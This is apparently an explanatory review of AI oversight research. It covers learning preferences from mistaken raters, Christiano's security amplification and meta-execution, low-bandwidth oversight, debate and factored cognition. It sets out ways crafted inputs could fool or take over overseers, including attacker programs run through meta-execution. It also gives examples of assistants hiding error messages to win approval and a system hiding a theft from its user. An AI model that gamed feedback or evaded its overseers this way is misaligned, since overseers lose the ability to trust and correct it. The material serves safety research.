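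The researchers were also cautious about the successful versions, concluding that the loss from approximating planning with a neural network outweighs the gain from learning biases. An exact planner that assumed rationality scored between 87.5% and 98.9% on the six noiseless simulated people, mostly well above the learned planners. But it averaged only 71.9% across all 12 simulated people, because it failed badly on several of the noisy ones. These results therefore support learning the biases somewhat more than the researchers concluded.

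This approach could deal with the crafted message if developers included it in tasks where they already knew that draft A was better. The learner could then discover that the message reverses people's choices and correct for it. This defends against known attacks, and developers could keep adding new ones as they found them. But it depends on people making the same mistakes on new inputs as on the ones already tested, and an attacker looks for inputs where that isn't true. Assuming that people are close to rational is worse still, because that assumption fails on exactly the inputs that an attacker wants.

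### Deciding which judgements count

Another response is for developers to state openly which judgements should count as evidence of what someone wants. They might give more weight to calm, informed choices than to hurried ones. In the worked example, counting only the choices made without the message would restore the correct gap of +2.2/β.

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider evidence from inside the person's reasoning. In their example, a poker player, Alice, calls a bet. She may want to win money and believe from the cards that she has the better hand, or she may want to flatter her opponent Bob by losing and believe from his confident manner that he has the better hand. She calls in both cases but reasons differently, so someone who could read the steps in her reasoning could tell what she wants. They add that this works only if the reader correctly understands what each step represents,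 which is itself a hard problem.

A person's bias can even help a method learn what they want, if the method models the bias correctly. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a person has to choose whether to risk going near a hole to reach a reward. A rational person keeps away whichever reward they prefer, so their choice doesn't reveal their preference. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward they value more, which does. The damage therefore comes mostly from misunderstanding the bias. This is less of a concern for biases that psychologists have studied for decades than for one that a new attack exploits and nobody has modelled.

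A rule about which judgements count is also hard to write. A rule that ignored any message that changed the person's mind would exclude a critic who had found a ruinous clause. If it accepted only calm, well-argued messages, the attacker would learn to write them. A rule is more secure if it depends on something the attacker cannot influence, such as whether the person gave their verdict before an outsider's message arrived. This can work when the attack comes separately from the work under review, but in approval training the work itself may be the crafted input, and the person has no earlier verdict on it.

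### Modelling what the rater saw and believed

A third reply is to explain the rater's mistakes by what they believed. If a rater approved the robot hand because they thought it had grasped the ball, their approval is good evidence that they want the ball grasped. A learner that accounted for the false belief could credit the approval to grasping rather than to what the hand actually did.

Lang and colleagues expressed this idea mathematically. They kept the noisy-choice formula but replaced the true reward of each option with the reward the rater expects, given what they saw. They compared this corrected method with standard training in four versions of the software-installation problem, using simulated raters whose beliefs the learner knew exactly. Standard training found the best policy in none of them. The corrected method found it in three, although Lang and colleagues attributed one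 of these successes to luck.

The remaining failure comes from missing information. A successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so the rater's feedback reveals only an average value for the two cases. A reward function that assigns an enormous value to success with suppressed errors fits that feedback, and training may still produce an assistant that hides errors. Even a perfect model of the rater cannot recover a preference that never affects the feedback.

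Lang and Forré illustrate this with computer code. Suppose a rater cares about four features of a program: whether it has a security vulnerability, whether it has a syntax error, how simple it is, and whether it does its job. The rater scores four programs and misses a vulnerability in one of them. Because the rater believes none of the programs is vulnerable, a learner can't tell from the scores how much the rater dislikes vulnerabilities, and could even conclude that the rater likes them.

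We can add a fifth program, with a vulnerability that the rater does notice. The rater gives it −4, and gives 1 to the otherwise identical program with the missed flaw. The learner can calculate that a vulnerability should lower a score by 5 points. If it also has information that the other program is vulnerable, it can correct that program's score from 1 to −4, even though the rater never found the flaw. But this requires information about both what is really in each program and what the rater believed. The rater must also sometimes notice every kind of flaw that can occur, and an attacker would prefer a kind that raters never notice.

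Nobody can write down a rater's beliefs in full, so Lang and Forré suggest using AI models to represent them. One model would read the work and represent what is really there, while a second would represent what the rater thinks is there. Developers might build the second by prompting the first to think like a typical human evaluator, or by using a less capable version from earlier in its training. Lang and Forré call this part of their proposal the most speculative and have not tested it. An attacker could defeat it by finding an input on which the first model misreads the work, or one that fools the real rater but not the simulated one.

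Lang and colleagues proved that small errors in a model of the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred reward, provided the feedback contains enough information to determine that reward. This result is reassuring about everyday inaccuracy but much less so about crafted inputs, because the theorem measures the error in the modelled beliefs regardless of how often each input occurs. If one rare input makes the rater almost certain of something false when the model predicted doubt, the error is large and the guarantee may no longer apply.

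One part of this approach does hold up well against an adversary. Standard training often gives the reward model access to everything that happened, although the rater saw only some of it, so the reward model can give credit to things the rater never saw. Lang and Forré point out that developers can avoid this mismatch by showing the reward model only what the rater saw while it learns from the feedback. The developers need only a record of what was on the rater's screen, which persuasive writing cannot change. This solves a smaller problem than the other replies attempt, since it does nothing about a rater who misjudges what is on the screen.

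### When the values themselves are unreliable

All these replies assume that the person has stable values, which mistakes merely hide. In 2018 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, questioned this assumption. Machine learning systems often fail on adversarial inputs and on inputs unlike their training data, and he saw no reason to expect human values to be free of similar problems. He had thought of human failures as like software bugs, which appear in rare cases, but he came to think it more likely that people behave sensibly only in a small region of possible situations and often behave badly outside it.

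People's ability to reason explicitly gives them some protection. Explicit reasoning has worked in environments very different from the ones in which humans evolved, and a person whose intuition and reasoning disagree at least feels confused and can slow down. Dai agreed that this often protects people from one another, but doubted that it would hold against much stronger optimisation. Intuition and reasoning can err in the same direction, as when people reason towards what they already want to believe, and a person can be so confident in one that they disregard the other. He suggested that Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults might be cases in which people had already exploited such weaknesses in others.

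Christiano accepted that people behave badly on some inputs. He and Dai disagreed mostly about how urgent the problem is and whether the comparison with machine learning helps to solve it. Dai argues by analogy, and nobody has measured how large the range of inputs is on which people behave sensibly. The persuasion experiments show that a conversation can change people's political attitudes, which gives some support to the weaker claim that values respond to pressure, but not to the claim that this range is small.

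Even the weaker claim causes difficulties for preference inference. In the worked example, the person had a settled preference for draft A, and the right answer was to recover it. If a message changes what someone values, there may be two sets of values and no neutral way to choose between them. Unfamiliar questions are harder still, because an overseer judging a plan for a society unlike any that has existed may have no settled view of it. The learner would then have no untouched 90% to recover.

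## Can dividing the work among copies make attacks harder to find?

A model trained to imitate an overseer, or to win the overseer's approval, inherits the overseer's weaknesses, meaning the inputs that the overseer judges badly. In October 2016 Paul Christiano, who later co-wrote the papers that introduced iterated amplification and debate, proposed removing these weaknesses between rounds of training. He called the problem security amplification. The goal is to use copies of an overseer to build a new one for which bad inputs are much harder to find. His candidate method, meta-execution, divides the work so finely that no copy sees the whole input or the whole chain of reasoning. This probably makes some attacks harder. But the case for it is informal, a system can fail even when each of its parts is safe, and Christiano later concluded that meta-execution can't work on its own.

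### What security amplification requires

Christiano measures a system's security by how hard it is to find an input on which the system behaves badly, meaning that it fails to do even roughly what people want. He thinks this matters more than the share of inputs that are bad. If finding a bad input would take longer than anyone has, nobody will come across one in practice.

The starting overseer, A, answers in about a second. Developers may use many copies of A, and anything else they have, to build a system A⁺ that takes up to a day per answer and is significantly more secure. They then train a fast model to imitate A⁺, and this model replaces A in the next round. The model does not need to become more capable from round to round, because the aim is only to remove weaknesses that came from the person. Weaknesses that the training itself adds are a separate problem.

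Each round has to multiply the difficulty of finding an attack. Suppose an attacker can make 1,000 tries a second and needs 1,000 tries to find an input that fools the original overseer. If each round makes the search ten times longer, ten rounds bring it to 10<sup>13</sup> tries, which would take more than 300 years. If each round only adds 1,000 tries, the total after ten rounds is 11,000, which would take eleven seconds. A smaller multiple also works but needs more rounds. Doubling the difficulty each round, for example, would take about 33 rounds to reach 10<sup>13</sup> tries.

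The starting overseer must also be fairly secure. If ordinary inputs often fool A, they will also fool the copies inside A⁺. Christiano believes people meet this condition, because other people can't reliably exploit them. The persuasion experiments are consistent with this, though they were not a very thorough search for a reliable exploit.

Even if all this works, it does not protect an overseer from the model it is currently training. The imitation step only works if someone can already tell whether the new model is behaving properly, which is the problem of informed oversight. Developers cannot skip imitation, because if A⁺ needs 100 copies of A for each answer, ten rounds without it would need 100<sup>10</sup>, or 10<sup>20</sup>, copies. The benefit comes after training, when developers could use a secure overseer to score the results of a very large search, with less risk that the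 search would find the overseer's blind spots.

### Why voting is not enough

Dividing a task among copies makes random failures more common. If an answer depends on ten copies and each fails 1% of the time, at least one fails in almost 10% of cases. Christiano therefore proposed a companion procedure, reliability amplification, which combines several usually reliable copies into a more reliable group. Three copies discuss the question and each proposes an action. Each then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the system picks at random among the proposals with the most votes.

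In the simplest case, where there is one right answer and the copies fail independently, dividing the work among copies works like a majority vote. A majority vote of three copies cuts a 10% failure rate to 2.8%. But if a crafted input makes each copy fail 90% of the time, the majority fails 97.2% of the time. Christiano's later account of the idea, *Universality and security amplification*, describes the extreme case. If a clever argument convinces one copy of him to sabotage a joint project, showing it to ten copies will convince all ten to do the same.

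Voting is also less reliable when there is more than one good answer. Suppose there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks at random. If the copies can't recognise one another's good answers, no vote can bring the failure rate below 1%.

Still, voting makes security amplification easier, because amplification then only has to make an attack unreliable, not stop it completely. If amplification cut the success rate of a crafted input from 90% to 10%, a vote of three would bring that down to 2.8%, and a vote among three such groups to about 0.23%, provided the remaining failures were independent.

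### How meta-execution works

The basic unit of meta-execution is a message, a short piece of text that can contain pointers to other messages or to copies of the overseer. A pointer is a label for something the reader has not opened, so a message can refer to an entire contract without showing any of it.

A copy that receives a message can do four things: open a pointer, create a new copy, send a message to a copy and read the reply, or finish by sending its own reply. Suppose the system has to decide whether a contract exposes the buyer to unlimited liability. The work might go like this:

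1. One copy receives the question "Does document D expose the buyer to unlimited liability?", where D is a pointer. It leaves D closed and asks a new copy which parts of D deal with liability.
2. The new copy opens D and finds pointers to 40 sections. It asks a further copy about each section.
3. Some of these copies divide their sections again, until a copy opens a single sentence. It replies that the sentence, S, caps the seller's liability for "losses", a term defined in another sentence, T.
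4. The replies travel back up. The first copy learns that S contains a cap and that the cap depends on T, so it asks whether the definition in T covers losses from late delivery.
5. When the first copy has learned enough, it replies. Other copies then turn the reply into an output, if necessary through questions as small as "What is the first character?" and "Is this number even or odd?"

Each copy has a budget, and opening a pointer or sending a message uses one unit. The first copy might start with a billion units, and any copy that asks a question has to give part of its budget to the copy that answers. A copy that runs out must reply at once, though it can reply that it needs more.

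Copies cannot change anything that has already been created. A copy that asks for a list to be sorted gets back a new list, and the old one stays as it was. Christiano chose this design so that a copy would only need to know what counts as an accurate and helpful reply. If copies could alter each other's work, each would also have to know how the others meant to use it.

In the version of iterated amplification that Christiano and colleagues tested in 2018, the person reads the full question and decides how to divide it. Meta-execution divides that step too, so most copies see only what other copies have written, and those copies try to avoid writing anything that a copy could not handle safely. An attacker who controls the original input has to get the attack through all this processing to reach any copy except those that open small pieces of the input directly.

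### A magic phrase

Christiano examined three kinds of attack to see whether this would help. In the simplest, the overseer fails badly whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". Nobody knows about this weakness, so nobody can tell the copies to avoid the phrase. Christiano insists on this condition because the method has to work even when the attackers are cleverer than the defenders, and the defenders then can't expect to find every weakness first.

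If the phrase appears in the input, the system can use the sentence it is in without any copy reading the three words together. One copy sees a pointer to the sentence, others each see a single word, and together they build a description of the meaning. For example, one message might state that a person lacks some property, with a pointer to another message that identifies that property as being engaged in some activity.

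A copy could still produce the phrase by accident while reporting what it has learned, and an attacker could try to bring this about. Christiano proposes that copies vary their wording at random. If a copy picks among ten equally good options for each of three words, any particular version has a one in a thousand chance of appearing. The attacker then has to arrange a situation in which the copies are likely to write the phrase despite this variation, which is probably much harder than writing it directly. Random wording doesn't protect against a common phrase such as "one more", but an overseer who failed on that wouldn't have been secure enough to start with.

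The phrase can still appear in a long computation when the wording is random. If the system sends 1,000 messages and each has a one in a thousand chance of containing the phrase, at least one will contain it about 63% of the time. Voting must prevent a single such failure from deciding the outcome.

Taking a long message apart word by word would take a lot of computation, but the system can spread the work over several rounds. In one round, copies can split a thousand-word message into sentences and read each sentence whole. In a later round, they can split the sentences into words. Copies can take more care over each task when the tasks are smaller.

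This defence is fairly convincing against exact wordings. It is much weaker against a dangerous idea, because an accurate paraphrase carries the idea too.

### An argument that convinces at every level

A harder case is an argument that is much more convincing than it deserves to be. Christiano supposes that the overseer handles human arguments well and usually has more accurate beliefs after hearing them. A far more capable system might still find arguments that persuade the overseer of almost anything. Splitting such an argument into words does not help, because somebody must eventually judge whether it is sound.

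Meta-execution would have to divide that judgement as well. A copy would be asked a question such as "Does conclusion X follow from premises A and B?", with X, A and B given as unopened pointers. It would have to work out how to answer without simply reading all three and relying on intuition. Christiano believes that people can find procedures that are at least slightly abstract in this way and that they would consider more accurate than their direct intuitions, but he treats this as an empirical question.

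Suppose an argument wrongly convinces the overseer, who then reviews a summary of the steps that led to the conclusion. If the summary no longer seems convincing, the review has exposed the problem. If it still seems convincing, a single step may be wrong, and dividing that step further may reveal the mistake. Alternatively, the overseer may also be wrong about whether such a series of steps should convince anyone. A further review could check that judgement, but the argument might survive that review and later ones too.

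Christiano calls an argument that survives every review a fixed point. Such an argument would limit how secure the system could become. If an attacker could find one within a million tries, an attack would take at most a million tries after ten rounds of tenfold improvement, rather than 10<sup>13</sup>.

He doubts it should count as an attack. Someone who understands exactly how they were convinced, and still thinks they should have been, is arguably convinced for reasons they endorse. He allows that a plainly wrong argument could convince someone in this way, but finds it very hard to think of a plausible example.

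Dividing the work among copies may fail to expose even ordinary mistakes in reasoning. Suppose that one contract in 1,000 is fraudulent, and that a screening test gives the right result for 99% of fraudulent contracts and 99% of honest ones. An AI system argues that a contract is almost certainly fraudulent because the test flagged it. The chance is only about 9%, because the test also flags about ten honest contracts for every fraudulent one. An overseer who overlooks this will accept the argument. The overseer will also approve the step from "a test that is 99% accurate flagged it" to "it is almost certainly fraudulent", and the general rule behind it, when asked to review them separately. Copies of the overseer could discover the error by working out how many contracts in 1,000 the test would flag, but only if one of them raises that question.

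For questions with a right answer, such as whether the contract is fraudulent, the overseer could endorse the argument at every level and still be wrong. Christiano's doubt is stronger for questions about values, where what people would endorse after full reflection may be the best standard available.

### An intuition that cannot be divided

People can sometimes answer a question within twenty seconds without knowing how they did it. Christiano expects meta-execution to reach such judgements eventually. Most of them may be sound, but an attacker could arrange for a decision to depend on one that isn't. His example is a thought experiment about simulations and torture so upsetting that someone answers irrationally.

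The copies can't look inside the intuition, but they can change how they use it. They can randomly reword the question many times, which removes errors that depend on one particular wording. They can check a description of the question for signs that intuition might be unreliable there, or compare the responses across similar cases. They can also treat the response as evidence. If a thought experiment makes people feel that some action is overwhelmingly important, that is a reason to take the action seriously, but it doesn't settle whether the action is that important.

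The picture experiments suggest that variation would help against some attacks, since Elsayed and colleagues' perturbations caused fewer mistakes when turned upside down. Variation would help less against Gaziv and colleagues' stronger perturbations if most variations of the picture still looked like the wrong animal.

Christiano says that if an intuition passes all these checks, it is unclear why anyone would call it a vulnerability. This has the same weakness as his reply about arguments, because most people could share an intuition about probability that holds up under many rewordings and is still false.

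Christiano's answers to all three cases are guesses about what people would do working this way, and he pointed out that people can test them by playing the part of the copies. One test would compare how well people judge arguments with and without dividing them up. In another, they would choose a simple idea and check whether a group could make decisions without any member encountering it, even when an adversary chose the inputs. Christiano had tried meta-execution himself in a programming project and came away more optimistic, though he reported no measurements. The 2018 experiments on iterated amplification could not test these claims, because they used a program in place of the person.

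### When the pieces are simpler than the whole

In *Universality and security amplification* Christiano tried to state more precisely why dividing a question should make it safer. He imagines a process that produces random questions, in which a person uses any strategy they like as long as they aren't trying to cause harm. Half the time, the process takes a random question and outputs one of the subquestions that come up in answering it. If µ(Q) is the probability that the process produces question Q, the complexity of Q is

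k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

With logarithms to base 2, a question that turns up once in a million samples has a complexity of about 20 bits.

Let k<sub>A</sub> be the complexity of the simplest question that works as an attack on one copy, and k<sub>0</sub> the level below which copies can't divide questions any further. The argument assumes that k<sub>A</sub> is greater than k<sub>0</sub>, so that every indivisible question is safe, and that every question above k<sub>0</sub> can be divided into strictly simpler ones. Under these assumptions, the group can break any input complex enough to be an attack into pieces that are all too simple to be one. An attack on the whole group therefore has to be more complex than an attack on a single copy, and building groups out of groups raises the required complexity again.

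Subquestions are not always simpler. "When did this happen?" can arise from asking whether an event helped to cause the Great Depression, or whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu. Because it has so many possible parents, the random process produces it often. If each question has N subquestions, a subquestion Q′ with parents Q<sub>1</sub>, Q<sub>2</sub> and so on satisfies

µ(Q′) > (µ(Q<sub>1</sub>) + µ(Q<sub>2</sub>) + …) / 2N.

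The factor of 2 appears because the process picks a subquestion only half the time. When N is 16, a subquestion gets at least 1/32 of its parents' combined probability, so it is certain to be simpler than any parent that makes up no more than 1/32 of that total. This guarantee requires the subquestion to omit about five bits of information about which parent it came from.

The question "Does this sentence contain a deadline?" easily passes as simpler than its parent, because it could come from almost any contract. The formula doesn't guarantee this for "Does clause 14 still cap liability under the unusual definition in Schedule 9?", which could come from very few. But that kind of question would catch a clause whose meaning depends on a definition elsewhere. Christiano says his definition can't be the right one and expects a better one to replace it. Any version seems likely to face this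 tension, though, because noticing that two pieces are dangerous together requires information about both.

Christiano also suggested checking that the simplest questions are safe by having people deliberately search for attacks. A person who writes a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce 2 million. If deliberate searching finds attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling, a year of the team's work is equivalent to testing between 20 million and 2 billion random questions. Christiano would be surprised if such a search found an attack on a careful, well-briefed overseer. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10<sup>8</sup> random questions would contain no attack, but fairly unsafe assuming it for 10<sup>30</sup>.

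Those figures are his intuitions, and they count tries, which may not be a good measure of an attacker's work. An attacker who practised on a good model of the overseer, as Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary did, would need few tries on the real overseer and might find a weakness that ten people writing questions for a year would miss.

### Safe parts that run an attacker's program

The argument about complexity also assumes that a group behaves well if every copy in it does. Christiano acknowledges that this can fail even without an attacker. Suppose one copy asks what the user wants and receives a description of the user's values, and another then asks which behaviour is best according to that description. Both questions sound innocent, but the description is only a guess, and the behaviour that scores best on it might include stopping the user from correcting it. In the discussion of Wei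 Dai's *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Christiano agreed that a giant organisation made of aligned agents can be unaligned. He suggested asking instead what to do given that the description is the best guess about the user's values, which leaves room for checking with the user.

Eric Langlois described how an attacker could exploit the gap between the parts and the whole. He received $3,000 for this objection after Christiano's *Prize for probable problems* offered at least $10,000, in March 2018, for the best evidence that his approach to alignment was doomed.

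It starts from the observation that meta-execution appears to be Turing complete, so it can carry out any computation a computer can, given enough time and memory. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one at a time, according to a table of rules. In meta-execution, one pointer could hold the tape and another the current position. A copy would then see only something like "The symbol is 1, and the rule says to write 0 and move right." Nothing in this message could mislead anyone, so every copy would follow its rule correctly. Together, the copies would run whatever program the attacker had written into the input, and could produce whatever output the attacker wanted.

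Meta-execution could in principle use copies too limited to do this, but Langlois suspects that any version able to answer general questions will be Turing complete. Systems often become Turing complete by accident. For example, a computer can perform any calculation using only the processor instruction that moves data from one place to another. In return-oriented programming, attackers who can't add their own code to a program take it over by running fragments of its existing code in an order they choose. Limiting total computation would not help much, since a harmful program can be short.

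The objection shows that limiting what each copy sees is not enough to make the group safe, but it doesn't show that an attacker can take control. A system that can run any program need not obey every program it is given, just as a lawyer can work through a pricing formula in a contract without doing what the contract's author wants. To take control, the attacker also needs the program's result to affect what the system does next, much as return-oriented programming requires some initial control over which code fragment runs.

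Meta-execution may make that step easier. Suppose a schedule to the contract contains a long formula, and the copies must evaluate it to find out what the contract requires. The formula is a program that outputs the sentence "The reviewer should approve this contract." If the copies report this as a plain answer, a copy higher up may see the recommendation without any sign that the other party wrote it. Labelling everything that comes from the input would help, but every copy would have to keep the labels when it paraphrases.

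Developers might have to accept that the system can run arbitrary programs, and hope that harmful inputs are hard to find or seldom work. William Saunders added that the narrow views protecting each copy make the system as a whole less secure, because they make it harder to notice such an input. Someone who read the whole schedule might wonder why a price needs 900 lines of rules, but a copy that sees one line has no reason to be suspicious.

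Christiano described Langlois's point as an intuition pump for why security amplification is probably harder than people might think. That seems about right, since Langlois identified a kind of attack that the three test cases leave out, but nobody in the exchange determined how hard it would be to carry out.

### Why meta-execution cannot work on its own

Christiano later added a note to his 2016 proposal, saying that he still found the basic approach plausible but that it had become clear to him that meta-execution could not work by itself. He did not explain why in the note.

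The most likely reason is that people have abilities they can't divide. Wei Dai pointed to translation. Someone who has learned French from many examples can translate a sentence when they see all of it, but may be unable to explain how. They can only draw on this knowledge by translating, so much of it is lost if each copy sees only one word. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano accepts this and proposes to keep dividing tasks even though the system would lose some abilities. After enough rounds, it might have no knowledge of French and have to use a dictionary.

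This would explain why Christiano wrote that meta-execution fails "on its own". He had hoped it would make an overseer more capable as well as more secure. If meta-execution loses knowledge that the person had, the system has to get it back from somewhere else. However, Christiano doesn't connect the translation problem to his note, and an earlier comment may also have contributed. In the prize discussion, he recalls that this comment ruled out some lines of argument about security amplification and made him lower his overall goals, although he thought the scheme survived in a slightly different form.

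Getting the knowledge from outside brings back some of the original danger. A dictionary is fairly safe, but a human translator who reads whole sentences can be fooled by their content, and so can a model trained on that translator's work. Christiano acknowledges that using such sources means weighing their benefits against their risks, but he hopes at least to keep this risk separate from the overseer's training.

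## How little can the overseer see and still do the job?

The less each copy of the overseer sees, the fewer ways there are to attack it. But people do many things well only when they can see a whole sentence, picture or request, so a narrow view makes them less capable. Christiano's estimates suggest that a view narrow enough to be safe might hold only about two arbitrary words. In experiments with narrow views, people have seen far more than that and still struggled.

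### How an attack spreads

William Saunders, in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), distinguished two kinds of overseer that readers of Christiano's work could easily confuse. In high-bandwidth oversight, each copy is a person who has between 15 minutes and a day, reads as much of the input as that time allows, and sees the answers that other copies send back. In low-bandwidth oversight, each copy may see only inputs from a small fixed set, and this limit applies to other copies' answers as well as the original question. The copy passes on anything else unopened, behind a pointer, as in meta-execution.

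The second design is meant to stop corruption from spreading between copies. Some input might turn a copy against the system, and that copy could then show the same input to others. Saunders's examples are misleading philosophical arguments, blackmail, and the human equivalent of an adversarial image. Corruption could also start without an attacker. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. If his copies did three million days of work between them, there would be about a 95% chance of at least one such day. The other copies can outvote one rogue copy unless it has already won them over.

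In low-bandwidth oversight, a corrupted copy can send only messages from the fixed set. If none of those messages can corrupt a recipient, the corruption cannot spread. The corrupted copy can still lie, for instance by reporting that a contract contains no liability clause, but voting can deal with an isolated lie.

### Two words at a time

Saunders takes the size of the set from Christiano's two figures for random questions, 10<sup>8</sup> as fairly safe and 10<sup>30</sup> as fairly unsafe. Counting random questions is not quite the same as counting possible inputs, because a random sample favours common questions and can repeat them. But Christiano also describes the result as an "impoverished overseer" who can answer only the billion most common questions, so Saunders's reading seems close to what he meant. Saunders converted the two figures into more familiar units:

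| What one copy could see | 10<sup>8</sup> inputs | 10<sup>30</sup> inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary words from a 10,000-word vocabulary | 2 | 7 |
| Words of typical English | 10 | 38 |
| Arbitrary lowercase letters | 5 | 20 |
| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 6 | 24 |

The first entry is exact, since 10,000 × 10,000 is 10<sup>8</sup>. An input in typical English can be longer because earlier words make later ones easier to predict. Saunders's figures work out to about six likely choices per word.

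A small set is attractive because people could check all of it. At one input a minute, checking 10<sup>8</sup> inputs would take one person about 190 years without a break, or a thousand people working 40-hour weeks about ten months, which is expensive but possible. Checking 10<sup>30</sup> inputs at the same rate would take all eight billion people on Earth about 240 trillion years.

Checking a random sample would take much less work than checking every input, but it offers little protection against an attacker who searches for the rare inputs that work. If testers tried three million random inputs and found no attack, they could be 95% confident that fewer than one input in a million was an attack. That still allows for nearly 100 attacks among 100 million inputs, and an attacker needs only one. Even a complete check could miss attacks, because an input that misleads nearly everyone may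 also mislead the person checking it.

### An overseer that fits in a table

If the set of inputs is finite, the person doesn't have to be present. Developers could show the person every input in advance, record the responses, and have the system look them up. If the person's response to some input varied, developers could record several responses and have the system choose one at random. Saunders points out that anyone who doubts that many copies of a lookup table could do a task should also doubt that a low-bandwidth overseer could do it.

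This is a less serious problem than it sounds. A table with 200 entries, giving the sum of any two digits with or without a carried 1, is enough to add numbers of any length. Christiano hopes that people's responses to simple questions could form a similar core for reasoning, from which a large enough group could build behaviour of any sophistication. If people can reason in this open-ended way, some such core must exist, because a person's responses to every question they could put into words in a lifetime would be enough. Finding a small core is much harder. Christiano thought that if amplification worked, there was about a 50% chance that it would use an explicit core that researchers understood, and that otherwise it would use a messier one learned from people.

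The table also changes what the AI system learns. A high-bandwidth overseer brings common sense to each decision, and can often judge a good summary of a hard choice without a theory of how to choose. A table cannot do this, so people would first have to work out explicit methods of reasoning, even about difficult philosophical questions, and the AI would learn those methods. Saunders said understanding this made him more nervous about whether Christiano's approach would work.

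### Skill that works only on whole sentences

Wei Dai's translation example shows what a table would leave out. Dai asked how copies of the overseer that see only fragments of a sentence could match even an ordinary machine translator. The only way he could think of was for each copy to carry out one tiny step of the machine's arithmetic, like a "human transistor", so the overseer's knowledge of French would contribute nothing.

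Christiano thought the copies could do better by working from text to meaning and from meaning to new text. They would try each way of splitting a sentence in two, list plausible meanings for both parts, and ask which combinations made sense. They could also ask whether a phrase was an idiom and search a database for similar ones. Dai gave him an ambiguous English sentence about restless schoolchildren. Christiano sketched how the copies would reach one of its meanings, but said that reaching the other would take a much deeper analysis and perhaps a very large database search.

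Even if this worked, a model trained to imitate the copies would have to learn how to analyse language, which may be harder than learning to translate. In 2018, machine learning could translate but could not analyse language in this way. A rival developer who trained on whole sentences would also avoid the extra work. Dai concluded that amplification could be secure, by dividing tasks finely enough, or match the best AI systems, but not both.

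Christiano's fallback was to let the overseer lose its ability to understand French and have it consult human translators, though a crafted sentence could still corrupt them. He said that guarding against this would require reasoning about human psychology, and regarded it as a separate problem that arises whether a system learns from a potentially harmful source or only consults it. Keeping the translators separate from the overseer does have some value, because if the copies receive a translator's answer only as a claim to weigh, in pieces too small to corrupt them, a fooled translator could cost the client money but should not turn the overseer against the client.

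### Arguing down to one pixel

Pictures raise the same difficulty, since people recognise a cat at a glance and can't fully explain how. Christiano's answer, which Saunders quotes, was a game inspired by Geoffrey Irving's work on debate. Two debaters try to convince a judge about what a picture shows. One might say it is a cat because it has pointy ears, then support this with a simpler claim, for example that two lines meeting at 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background. If they eventually disagree about a single pixel, the judge may look at that pixel.

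A judge in this game needs very little bandwidth. If each exchange halves the disputed area, 20 exchanges narrow a million pixels to one, and a pixel in ordinary digital colour has fewer than 17 million possible values. Christiano had played three rounds and believed that an honest debater could win quite easily. Copies of the overseer could then follow the argument in reverse, from pixels up to "cat". Dai replied that this works only when the judge understands what distinguishes the two answers. People can reliably tell apart two similar faces without being able to say how they differ, so the debaters would have no simpler claims to offer.

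OpenAI's 2018 image experiment used the same idea. The full picture represented more information than a person could handle, and each pixel represented one point in a discussion. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* describes an improved version, in which the judge is an image classifier that sees only 4 of a picture's 36 cells. Its results show that a very narrow view can be enough if it is chosen well. The judge identified 60.6% of handwritten digits with random cells and 99.2% with the cells that best supported the answer of a classifier that saw the whole picture, matching that classifier's accuracy. On colour photographs of animals and vehicles, choosing cells this way raised the judge's accuracy from 39.3% to 70.2%, compared with 70.9% for a classifier that saw the whole picture.

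The same experiment shows the danger of letting someone else choose what the judge sees. A lone adviser picked an answer and the four cells that made that answer look most convincing to a judge trained only on random cells. On all six versions of the image sets, the more thoroughly the adviser searched for convincing cells, the less often its answer was right, even though every cell it showed was genuine. A misleading selection could therefore make a low-bandwidth overseer wrong even if nothing in the fixed set could corrupt it.

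### Keeping the user in control

Dai's larger worry was that narrow views would also destroy an overseer's sense of how to help someone safely. Researchers call an AI system corrigible if, roughly, it tries to help its user and keeps the user in control. Dai considered how he would do this himself. He would form a picture of the user, use it to work out what a request meant, and then look for an action that respected the user's values and left the user in charge. Much of this depends on knowledge of people that nobody can put into words.

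A copy without that knowledge might take requests too literally and fail to notice when one was ambiguous. If the user asked for money, for example, the system might hack into a bank because it didn't know the user would object. It could learn from outsiders, but showing them whole situations exposes them to attack, and showing them only fragments loses the knowledge again. Dai saw no clear way to learn corrigibility safely.

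Christiano answered that hacking a bank out of ignorance would be a failure of competence, which a competent system would probably avoid. Corrigibility, as he meant it, rules out working against the user's control, such as hiding the theft because the user would stop it. He hoped that a small core could meet this standard from the start and become more competent as developers amplified it. Dai then said he had seriously misunderstood the term. That weakens Dai's objection but does not remove it, because a system that never resists correction can still do great harm before anyone notices that it needs correcting.

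Saunders suggested making up for the overseer's narrow view with preparation. The limit applies only while the overseer is working, so developers could spend as long as they liked beforehand writing a manual on how requests can go wrong and testing the overseer on difficult questions. Dai objected that a person following such detailed instructions would be running a program by hand, so developers might as well write the program. Christiano replied that amplification could turn a hopelessly slow procedure into a fast one, and that people can do more than hand-written code even when they see only small inputs. The first reason would apply equally to a program, so the case for keeping a person depends on the second.

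### What people lost when they worked in pieces

Factored cognition is the idea that people can do complex thinking by dividing it into small tasks, each of which someone can do without knowing the wider purpose. Ought, a research organisation, studied it with human participants. The participants could see much more at once than low-bandwidth oversight would allow, but the experiments are still relevant because, as Saunders notes, if high-bandwidth oversight can't do a task, low-bandwidth oversight can't either.

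In the first experiment, which Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans describe in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, 103 programmers worked in relay on 40 mathematical programming puzzles between September and November 2018. Each player had ten minutes, then left notes and code for someone who had not seen the earlier work. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for a puzzle. The relay players solved four puzzles in 48 hours of combined work, or one for every 12 hours. This comparison exaggerates how much efficiency was lost by dividing the work, because the players were inexperienced and only 25 puzzles had chains of more than five people. Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that the relay was probably less efficient than one person working alone.

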